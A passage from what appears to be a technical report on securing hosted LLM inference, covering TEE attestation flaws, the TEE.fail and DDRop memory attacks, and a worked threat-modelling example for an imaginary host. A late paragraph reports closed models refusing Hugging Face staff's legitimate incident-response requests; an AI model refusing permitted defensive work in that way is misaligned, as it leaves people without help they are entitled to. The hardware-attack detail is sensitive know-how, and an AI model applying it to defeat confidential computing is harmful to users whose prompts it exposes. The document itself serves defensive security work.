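KTibow demonstrated what Venice could do, which isn't evidence that anyone at Venice did it. The flaw is still serious, because end-to-end encryption is supposed to protect users even if the company in the middle is dishonest. Putting the reply key inside the encrypted prompt and having the client sign the whole request with a key that the TEE can verify would fix both problems.

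Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March had missed the flaw. Miller did one, and hackerspace founder Juraj Bednar did two. Four independent reviews, each with an even chance of finding the flaw, would all miss it only about 6 percent of the time. It seems more likely that the chance was much lower, or that the reviewers all concentrated on the attestation and paid less attention to the message around it.

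The registry's automatic tests had the same limitation. Of 22 models in its table, only one passed every check that applied to it, and that was one of Venice's. (Many of the others failed simply because they were offline or exposed no attestation.)

### Attacks on the hardware

An attacker with physical access to the server may be able to defeat the TEE. Researchers have demonstrated this several times since 2025, most importantly with TEE.fail and DDRop.

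TEE.fail, an attack from October 2025, uses a small device placed between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes the attack as taking three minutes and defeating the protections of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Similar attacks a month earlier worked only on DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use.

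TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, but its most damaging result is that it can let an attacker forge attestations. A forged attestation has a correct signature and measurement, so a client that receives one encrypts its prompt to the attacker's key. Secret Network, which runs a network of TEE machines, lists the affected Intel processors as the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6.

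DDRop, an attack published in September 2026, leaves old values in memory by blocking updates to them. Researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google built a device for under $200 that sits in the same place and makes the memory silently ignore some of the processor's writes. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that the processor doesn't notice because these designs don't guarantee freshness, meaning that a value read from memory is the latest one written. Guaranteeing it across a server's large memory would add a lot of overhead. The processor can check only that a value is validly encrypted, and old values still decrypt correctly.

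On Intel TDX, the researchers used DDRop to attack the tables that control which virtual machine may use which part of memory. Trusted firmware clears a table before using it. If DDRop drops that write, the table keeps whatever the attacker left there, and the attacker's own virtual machine can then read or change protected memory. The researchers read a victim's private data this way. They also switched a victim virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory unencrypted, and restored the original settings to hide the attack.

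Their third result on TDX matters most for private inference. They overwrote the stored launch measurement, so a machine under the attacker's control could pass the client's check as a trusted one. They demonstrated the first two results only in TDX's default mode, so a host that uses TDX's optional, stricter integrity mode may be better protected against those attacks.

Both attacks require control of the server's software and brief physical access to the machine. A remote intruder like the one at NEAR AI controls the software but has no physical access, and a technician in a large data centre may be able to reach the machine without controlling its software. The server's owner has both, so the attacks matter a great deal to a customer who wants protection from the host, though they do little to help an outsider.

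Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail by treating physical attacks of this kind as out of scope for their memory encryption. Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to guard against physical access. Some companies that sell TEE services advertise protection from the machine's owner, so customers have good reason to expect it even if the chip makers don't promise it.

Secret Network quickly assured its users that neither data nor funds were at risk. Phala told customers that they didn't need to do anything, and said it was working with Intel, Secret Network and NEAR AI on a standard called Proof of Cloud. The standard is supposed to show that a TEE is in a known data centre, where strangers can't open the case. That is a sensible response, but by backing it the companies also concede that an attestation isn't enough by itself, because a chip gives the same signature in a guarded building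 as in somebody's garage.

Proving a machine's location is difficult. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google Cloud's attestations contain no real endorsement from Google as the operator, for either TDX or SEV-SNP. Outsiders also can't rebuild Google's firmware for comparison, because Google builds its own version with proprietary tools. Proof of Cloud instead uses witnesses to vouch for the machine, so the customer has to trust the witnesses.

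Location matters most on decentralised networks, where many independent owners supply the hardware. 0G (2026) announced one such service in March, using Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs, and described unauthorised access to data as "physically impossible", although TEE.fail had been public for over four months. If such a network spreads requests evenly and independently over 200 machines and an attacker owns one, a session of 100 requests has about a 39 percent chance of reaching that machine at least once.

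### What Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic have designed

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in June 2024, is the best-known large deployment. It handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The servers use Apple's own chips and have no general remote login for staff. Before sending a request, the device checks that the server's software appears in a public log to which Apple can only add entries. It encrypts the request to keys held by servers that pass this check. Apple designed the servers to keep no user data after returning the answer, and it publishes the software so researchers can examine it.

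Apple also sends requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Apple. Ordinary private inference leaves that address visible. Hiding it also makes it harder for an insider to steer a particular person's requests to a compromised server. But Apple makes the chip, the server software and the device that does the checking, so the customer depends heavily on one company. A provider that hosts open-weight models at least uses processors, GPUs and client software from different suppliers.

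The *Confidential Inference Paper*, by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, distinguishes protecting users' prompts and answers (confidential data) from protecting the model's weights (confidential model). Protecting the weights would help a developer whose closed model runs on another company's machines. The service provider has to guarantee isolated processors and memory, a trusted execution environment (TEE), attestation of the running software, and restricted access for operators.

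The paper considers two ways to extend confidential computing to the accelerator, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic. The accelerator can have its own confidential mode, as NVIDIA's GPUs do, or an ordinary accelerator can be connected to a TEE on the main processor. The second approach matters to Anthropic because Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip, but it also requires securing the connection between the processor and the accelerator.

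OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, Miller reports. It had already published a white paper on Private Safety Processing, its plan for detecting abuse while customers keep their own text. The two projects depend on each other because a developer that can't read prompts also can't search them for misuse. One solution is to run the safety classifiers inside the TEE and release only their verdicts. Customers would then have to check the classifier's code as well, because a classifier that reports too much would leak private information.

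### What it costs in speed

Shi and colleagues measured throughput losses of at most 10.7 percent for GIFT with confidential computing, including the overhead of GIFT's own work to separate users. Most of a TEE's overhead comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the GPU, so a model that spends longer calculating for each byte transferred should lose less throughput.

Getting and checking the attestation also takes time. In the registry's tests, NEAR AI's working models took between 2 and 5.6 seconds, while two models that RedPill served through another host, Chutes, took 37 and 66 seconds. A three-second delay would be annoying before every message, but a client that checks once and then sends 100 requests to the same machine adds an average of only 0.03 seconds per request. The client has to check again if the machine restarts or the gateway moves the session.

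Confidential computing also makes debugging harder, which may do more harm than the lost speed. If the TEE is working as intended, engineers can't look at failing requests or log in to a malfunctioning server. Every provider therefore has a reason to build a development mode and to leave it on longer than planned.

### Does it make trust unnecessary?

Attestation shows mathematically that the holder of a certain key signed a certain measurement. Whether the key is still safe and whether the measured code protects anybody are engineering questions, so attestation alone doesn't establish the strong claim that a customer no longer has to trust the provider at all. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs in Practice*, which introduces an inference service called Panda, speaks of offering a mathematical proof that the provider can't see users' data, but attestation doesn't supply one.

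According to NEAR AI's incident report, confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software running inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). An inference engine contains a lot of software, much of which changes every few weeks. A provider could reduce the risk by running much less software in the TEE, but the engine has to stay inside because it must read the prompt.

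Configuration matters as much as code and is easier to overlook. Trail of Bits audited the private inference system that Meta built for WhatsApp and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes one in which the system loaded some settings after taking the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to load other code without changing the attestation. WhatsApp fixed the problem.

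zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* examined software that both Phala and NEAR AI build on, and Phala promptly fixed what the auditors found. The audit covered the libraries for attestation and encrypted connections, some related tools, and the files that make up the machine image. It didn't cover SGLang, through which the intruder entered NEAR AI, or the message format that Venice used.

The seemingly poor record of TEE hosts in 2026 rests on a tiny sample. Phala, a TEE host, was apparently among the three providers OpenRouter removed, although Miller estimates that TEE hosts carry at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. If three of OpenRouter's 80 or so providers used TEEs and it had removed three providers at random, the chance of removing at least one TEE host would have been 11 percent. Volunteers can also inspect these hosts' public code and attestations, which exposes some faults that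 would have stayed hidden at an ordinary host.

TEEs move trust to code, configuration, chip makers and the people who check them, which can still be a large improvement. At an ordinary host, an employee with an administrator's login can read prompts, and customers have no way to find out. At a well-run private host, the same employee would have to install code whose measurement doesn't match the expected one, or open the server and attach a device to its memory. Either is much harder to do unnoticed, as long as someone's software refuses to send the prompt when the measurement is wrong. Customers who rely on an aggregator's "private" label without checking the measurement themselves are still trusting the aggregator's promise.

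## How should a provider or a customer scope a threat model?

A threat model should cover one service as it actually runs, including the systems used to administer it, and every promise in it should be testable. A provider that starts from a general list of AI risks will probably spend time on problems its customers are responsible for, and may overlook a monitoring dashboard that an intruder could use to get in.

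### A procedure in nine steps

1. Fix the service and its owner. Name the product and models that the document covers, and one person who can accept a risk on the company's behalf. A shared pool and a dedicated deployment need separate documents if they keep customers apart in different ways.

2. Draw the request path and the control plane. The path should include rejected and retried requests, because copies of those can end up where successful ones never go. The control plane includes every system that can change a server, watch it or log in to it.

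3. List the assets. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, give a useful checklist: models, application material such as system prompts, users' data, training data, the model's intended behaviour, and the capacity and billing of the service.

4. Mark the trust boundaries. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, puts data logging behind a boundary of its own, which is a good idea. It also assumes that data moving inside a boundary is secure. An inference host shouldn't copy that assumption, since the processes inside an engine often accept messages without checking who sent them.

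5. Choose attackers by the access they start with. Leave out a class only after checking it against every asset.

6. Write a claim for each asset that a test could disprove. "We protect customer data" can't fail a test. "Text sent from one account never produces a cache hit in another" can.

7. Record assumptions and exclusions, with a reason for each. *Governing the KV Cache*, for example, excludes weight theft and prompt injection because its defence only changes how the engine looks up cached text.

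8. Rank the risks by the harm they could do, the evidence that they happen, and how long they could go unnoticed. The ranking belongs to one service. *LLM in the Middle* scores threats separately for each deployment scenario, and considers unknown access to data a bigger problem on a third party's servers than on a company's own.

9. Give each risk a control, a test and an owner. If nobody can think of a test for a control, it belongs with the assumptions in step 7.

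### An example: drawing the service

Larch is an imaginary company that hosts eight open-weight models and handles five million requests a day. Direct customers send 40 percent of these, and the rest arrive through an aggregator. Larch rents whole GPU servers from a cloud company, lets direct customers upload adapters, and offers zero data retention (ZDR) to everyone. Its head of infrastructure is responsible for the threat model.

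In Larch's diagram, the request path is short, running from the gateway through the scheduler to the engine and back. The control plane is much larger. It has a deployment system, an adapter store, a monitoring dashboard, a build system, a staging cluster for testing new releases, and an error tracker that another company runs. Before they have named any attackers, Larch's engineers notice while drawing the control plane that the error tracker receives the full text of rejected requests. These include requests with a ZDR flag, so Larch is breaking its ZDR promise.

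All the aggregator's customers reach Larch through one account, so giving each account its own cache salt wouldn't isolate them from one another. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) recommends a salt for each group whose members trust one another, "with the boundary drawn by the layer that knows it". Only the aggregator knows who its customers are, so it has to send Larch a different anonymous identifier for each. Until it does, Larch gives each of the aggregator's requests its own random salt and loses the savings from caching them.

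The other boundary is between an uploaded adapter and the program that loads it. Attacking Cloud Service Providers warns that managed platforms often run code from customers' uploads under an identity that the provider created automatically and that can access far more than the job needs. It also warns that the logs then show an ordinary job. Larch therefore accepts only safetensors files and loads each one in a process that can read only one customer's adapters.

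### Which attacker can reach what?

In the table below, "yes" means the attacker's starting access is enough, and "flaw" means the attacker also needs a bug or a mistake.

| Attacker | Prompts and answers | Adapters | Credentials | Integrity of answers | GPU capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying tenant | Flaw | Flaw | Flaw | Flaw | Yes |
| Key thief | Flaw | Yes, the victim's | Flaw | Yes, for the victim | Yes |
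| Outside intruder | Flaw | Flaw | Flaw | Flaw | Flaw |
| Supply-chain attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aggregator | Yes, its customers' | No | Yes, those in its customers' prompts | Yes, for its customers | Yes |
| Larch administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner of the GPU servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network observer | Topic only | No | No | No | No |

The table has no row for states because they would act through one of the other attackers. Model copiers have nothing to gain from Larch. Fixing bugs won't help against the attackers whose rows are full of "yes". Larch can only limit the access its own administrators and suppliers have and try to notice misuse.

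### Claims that a test can disprove

| Asset | Larch's claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts under ZDR | A minute after the response, no disk holds the text, even if Larch rejected the request | Send marked prompts, some malformed, then search every log, backup and supplier's account |
| Adapters | Only the owner's account can load, replace or download one | Try all three from a second account |
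| Credentials | Nothing on an inference server opens the build system, the adapter store's other folders or the dashboard | Take the credentials from a spare server and try them |
| Integrity of answers | Every deployment runs the published weights, chat template and settings | Compare hashes at loading, and send each deployment a few prompts every hour that the model should refuse |
| GPU capacity | No customer can fill more than a fifth of a model's cache memory | Flood a test server from several accounts that share a payment card |

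The first test searches for marked text, so it won't find a KV cache on disk, which holds numbers. Larch therefore also has to check that the engine keeps its caches in memory. The last test uses several accounts because, according to *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, an attacker can get around limits on each account by opening more accounts, but not around limits on each organisation or payment method.

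The integrity claim also leaves out billing. Zhou and colleagues define service integrity with two conditions, which have to hold for every request x:

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

In the first condition, S(x) is the distribution of answers the service gives, M\*(x) is the distribution the promised model would give, D is an agreed measure of the difference, and ε allows for harmless numerical variation. In the second, c is the bill, τ is the number of tokens the service consumed, and π is the published price. Larch's hashes and refusal prompts cover much of the first condition, but a gateway that overcounted the tokens in every request by 10 percent would pass all five tests. Larch can catch this by recounting a sample of requests with the model's public tokenizer. Its customers can do the same for the text they see, though not for reasoning tokens that a service bills but doesn't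 return.

### Three risks in order

Larch ranks an intruder who reads live requests as the top threat. Several hosts had such intrusions in the autumn of 2026, and zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't prevent them. An intruder with access to the gateway for three days would be able to read 15 million prompts.

A replaced model or adapter ranks second. Prime Intellect's swap lasted 53 hours. If a swap of that length affected one of four equally busy deployments of a Larch model that receives a tenth of the traffic, about 276,000 answers would come from the wrong weights. Most of them would be normal, and the total is far below 15 million. A host whose customers build products for children could reasonably rank this threat first.

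The third risk is that one of the aggregator's customers detects another's prompt through a shared cache. This could affect three million requests a day, and researchers have measured such cache sharing on commercial routes. It ranks below the first two risks because the attacker usually has to know the text already. A tenant using too much GPU memory ranks lower still, because customers would notice a slow service but not a leak.

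These figures compare exposure. Nobody has published breach rates for inference hosts that would let Larch multiply them by a probability.

| Risk | Control | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder reads live requests | Dashboard and engine administration on a separate network, with outbound filtering | Try to reach both from outside every week, and send a fake key through each gateway every hour | Head of infrastructure |
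| Replaced model or adapter | Two people approve each release, and the loader checks its hash | Put an edited model on the staging cluster and see whether the alarm sounds within an hour | Head of model releases |
| Cache leak between the aggregator's customers | A random salt for each request until the aggregator sends identifiers | Send one long prompt from two aggregator accounts and look for cached tokens | Head of the engine team |

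### Exclusions and the risk that remains

Larch excludes theft of the base models' weights because anyone can download them. That exclusion covers the weights' secrecy but not their integrity. Umbra's *Threat model*, written for a service that runs open models on other people's Macs, makes the same distinction. It doesn't treat the weights as secret, but each catalogue entry specifies the exact hash of the weights file.

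It also excludes prompt injection in customers' applications, in which a web page or document contains instructions that the model follows. Larch receives one sequence of tokens and can't tell which parts the customer trusts. Zhou and colleagues place the boundary between trusted and untrusted text in the developer's application, and point out that current models have no mechanism that enforces it. The exclusion would no longer apply if Larch itself began running tools such as web search, because Larch would then fetch the untrusted text.

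The biggest remaining risk is the owner of the GPU servers, whose staff can access the machines. Larch has no trusted execution environment (TEE), so the only protection it can test against this risk is a contract. Larch should tell customers this plainly. Umbra similarly offers three trust levels and lists what each one guarantees, and the lowest provides little more than account controls.

An intruder could also read requests for an hour without touching a fake key. Larch can't rule that out, so it needs to investigate quickly when an alarm sounds. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help reconstructing the July attack, because they couldn't distinguish its staff from attackers. The team used an open-weight model on its own machines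 to work through more than 17,000 log events. A provider that hosts open models can easily keep one ready for this, on a server that doesn't share credentials with its other servers.

### The same exercise for closed weights and for a customer

If Larch agrees to host a closed model for a small laboratory, the table needs a new column for the weights, and the first exclusion no longer holds. A single copy of the weights would do permanent damage, so limits on outgoing data become worthwhile. The claims about prompts, adapters and capacity do not change.

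A law firm choosing a provider has to change more, because Larch is now one of the parties that could do harm. The firm also has fewer controls. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences, 20 of which protect against a provider or intermediary. Customers can use only six of those 20 without the provider's help. Five change the prompt before it leaves, for example by replacing names, and the sixth is the statistical test of whether an API serves the advertised model. The six include none of the ten cryptographic or hardware defences. The firm's scope therefore mostly covers what it sends, to whom, and what its software does with the answers.

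| Row | Host of closed weights | Customer choosing a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Paying tenant | Can also copy the model through its answers | Matters if the provider shares caches |
| Key thief | Can also use the key to copy the model | Runs up the customer's bill, so a spending limit comes first |
| Aggregator | Present only if the developer allows resale | Can read everything, but the customer can avoid it by buying directly |
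| Provider's administrator | Can also take the weights | An outsider whom the customer can't supervise |
| Owner of the GPU servers | Can also take the weights | Often unknown, so the customer has to ask |
| Author of a malicious web page or file | Still excluded | A new row, and a high one if agents can run commands |

### What the standard frameworks contribute

No single framework covers a serving platform well, and they do different jobs.

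| Framework | Version | Best use | What it leaves out about serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | None | Checking six kinds of harm at every boundary | Ranking, and anything missing from the diagram |
| MITRE ATLAS | 2026.07 | Following an intruder from entry to damage | Provider-side model substitution and false billing |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | August 2026 | Reviewing a customer's application | The same two, with no category for shared caches |
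| NIST control overlays | In development | Describing controls in terms auditors know | A published overlay for language models |

STRIDE is probably the best starting point for a host, because it can be applied to any system diagram the host has drawn. At Larch's boundary with the aggregator, spoofing would be someone else using the aggregator's key, and tampering would be a changed answer. Repudiation would be a dispute in which neither company can show who received a prompt. Information disclosure covers logs and caches, and denial of service covers aggregator traffic that crowds out direct customers. Elevation of privilege would be an ordinary request reaching an administrative route, which is how NEAR AI's intruder got in. STRIDE would have helped NEAR AI only if the company's diagram had included that route.

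Adaptations of STRIDE for AI mostly concentrate on the application. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, combine STRIDE with NIST's risk framework and the OWASP list. In their trial, the success rate of attacks on a chatbot fell from 80 to 15 percent, but they tested the chatbot from outside, so the result shows little about the servers behind it. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compared three methods on one system. All three found the denial-of-service risk in the system's most computation-heavy parts, and all three were weak on agents' behaviour and exposed system prompts. The study measured coverage against OWASP's ten categories, so a method could have covered them all and still missed a shared cache.

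ATLAS is a catalogue of what attackers do, arranged in 16 tactics such as initial access, credential access and exfiltration. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) includes lateral movement, a tactic added in October 2025, which covers intruders who move on to model registries and experiment trackers. It also labels techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realised, which helps a host separate laboratory results from known attacks. *CORTEX* (2025) cautions that ATLAS is for threat intelligence and doesn't score risks. MITRE has updated ATLAS monthly since the spring (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026), so a threat model should record which version it used. A host also needs ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary intrusions, to cover weaknesses unrelated to AI, such as a default password on a dashboard. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates ATT&CK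 version 20 to 13 October.

OWASP (2026) published the current Top 10 in August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that practitioners' votes count for three-quarters of the ranking and 7,714 incidents count for the rest. Prompt injection ranked first because of the votes and would have dropped off the list on the incident data alone. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases, which probably include few break-ins caused by a reused credential or an open dashboard. The list treats the model as a component inside an application, so it suits the law firm better than Larch. The entry most relevant to a host is unbounded consumption, which rose from tenth to sixth and now covers attackers who use stolen credentials to run up someone else's bill.

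NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a plan to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to five uses of AI, including language-model assistants and agents. (The project changed its name on 20 October, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) The only overlay text so far is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI. Larch can use the general catalogue now for access control, logging and supplier management, and add its own tests for caches and model identity.

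Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the 2025 OWASP list. None requires that customers be able to verify which model handled a request or how many tokens it used. Research has a similar gap. Of the 120 studies they coded, 44 percent concern the model's behaviour, such as jailbreaks and prompt injection, while 13 percent concern service integrity, availability, cost or accountability. A host that takes its threats from the literature will therefore find much more about jailbreaks than about its own billing.

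### Common scoping errors

Under Larch's rule, a threat model diagram includes any system that holds a credential for an inference server. Many diagrams stop at the API because that is the part customers see, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July got in through a dataset-processing pipeline, then collected cloud and cluster credentials.

Monitoring and test systems are most often left out of threat models, and gaps in both contributed to the breach at Phala. A test system can stay out of scope only if it has no real prompts, no working credentials and no network route to production. Few staging clusters meet all three conditions for long, because engineers like to test with realistic data.

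A contract doesn't stop an intruder or a routing error. Larch therefore lists its contract with the GPU owner as an assumption, so that nobody counts it as a control when assessing how well the company protects prompts.

The stakes can be high even when a model's weights are open, though some hosts assume otherwise. While Prime Intellect's endpoint was serving the altered model, an assessment limited to privacy would have found nothing wrong.

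Network Security Magazine advises customers to check that privacy settings such as zero data retention (ZDR) change where their requests go. A customer can send similar prompts with and without the setting and compare the hosts named in the responses. This tests the aggregator's choice of host, but the customer needs canaries to learn anything about what happens after the aggregator routes the request.

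Controls that work on their own can also fail when combined. For example, a TEE keeps the operator out, but tenants inside it may still share a cache. Zhou and colleagues found no study among the 120 they reviewed that tested how protections at different layers combine, so a host that relies on protections at two layers has to test the combination itself.

### When to reopen the threat model

Larch reopens its threat model the same day if a test fails, somebody uses a fake key, or a researcher reports a flaw in its engine or in another engine with similar code. Before launch, it reviews anything that adds a new kind of input, a tool that Larch runs, a place to store caches, or a company on the request path. A new owner at the aggregator also prompts a review, because different people may be able to read the traffic even if the software stays the same.

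A breach at another company matters if the two companies share a supplier. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier et al., 2026) lists a breach at the inference host Fireworks that affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. A company that uses Cursor may never have heard of Fireworks, so its threat model needs to list its suppliers' suppliers where it can identify them.

If none of this happens for three months, the owner should still rerun every test. Engineers often change timeouts, log levels and fallback rules without thinking of the changes as security decisions, and turning on detailed error logs for one afternoon is enough to make Larch's ZDR claim false.
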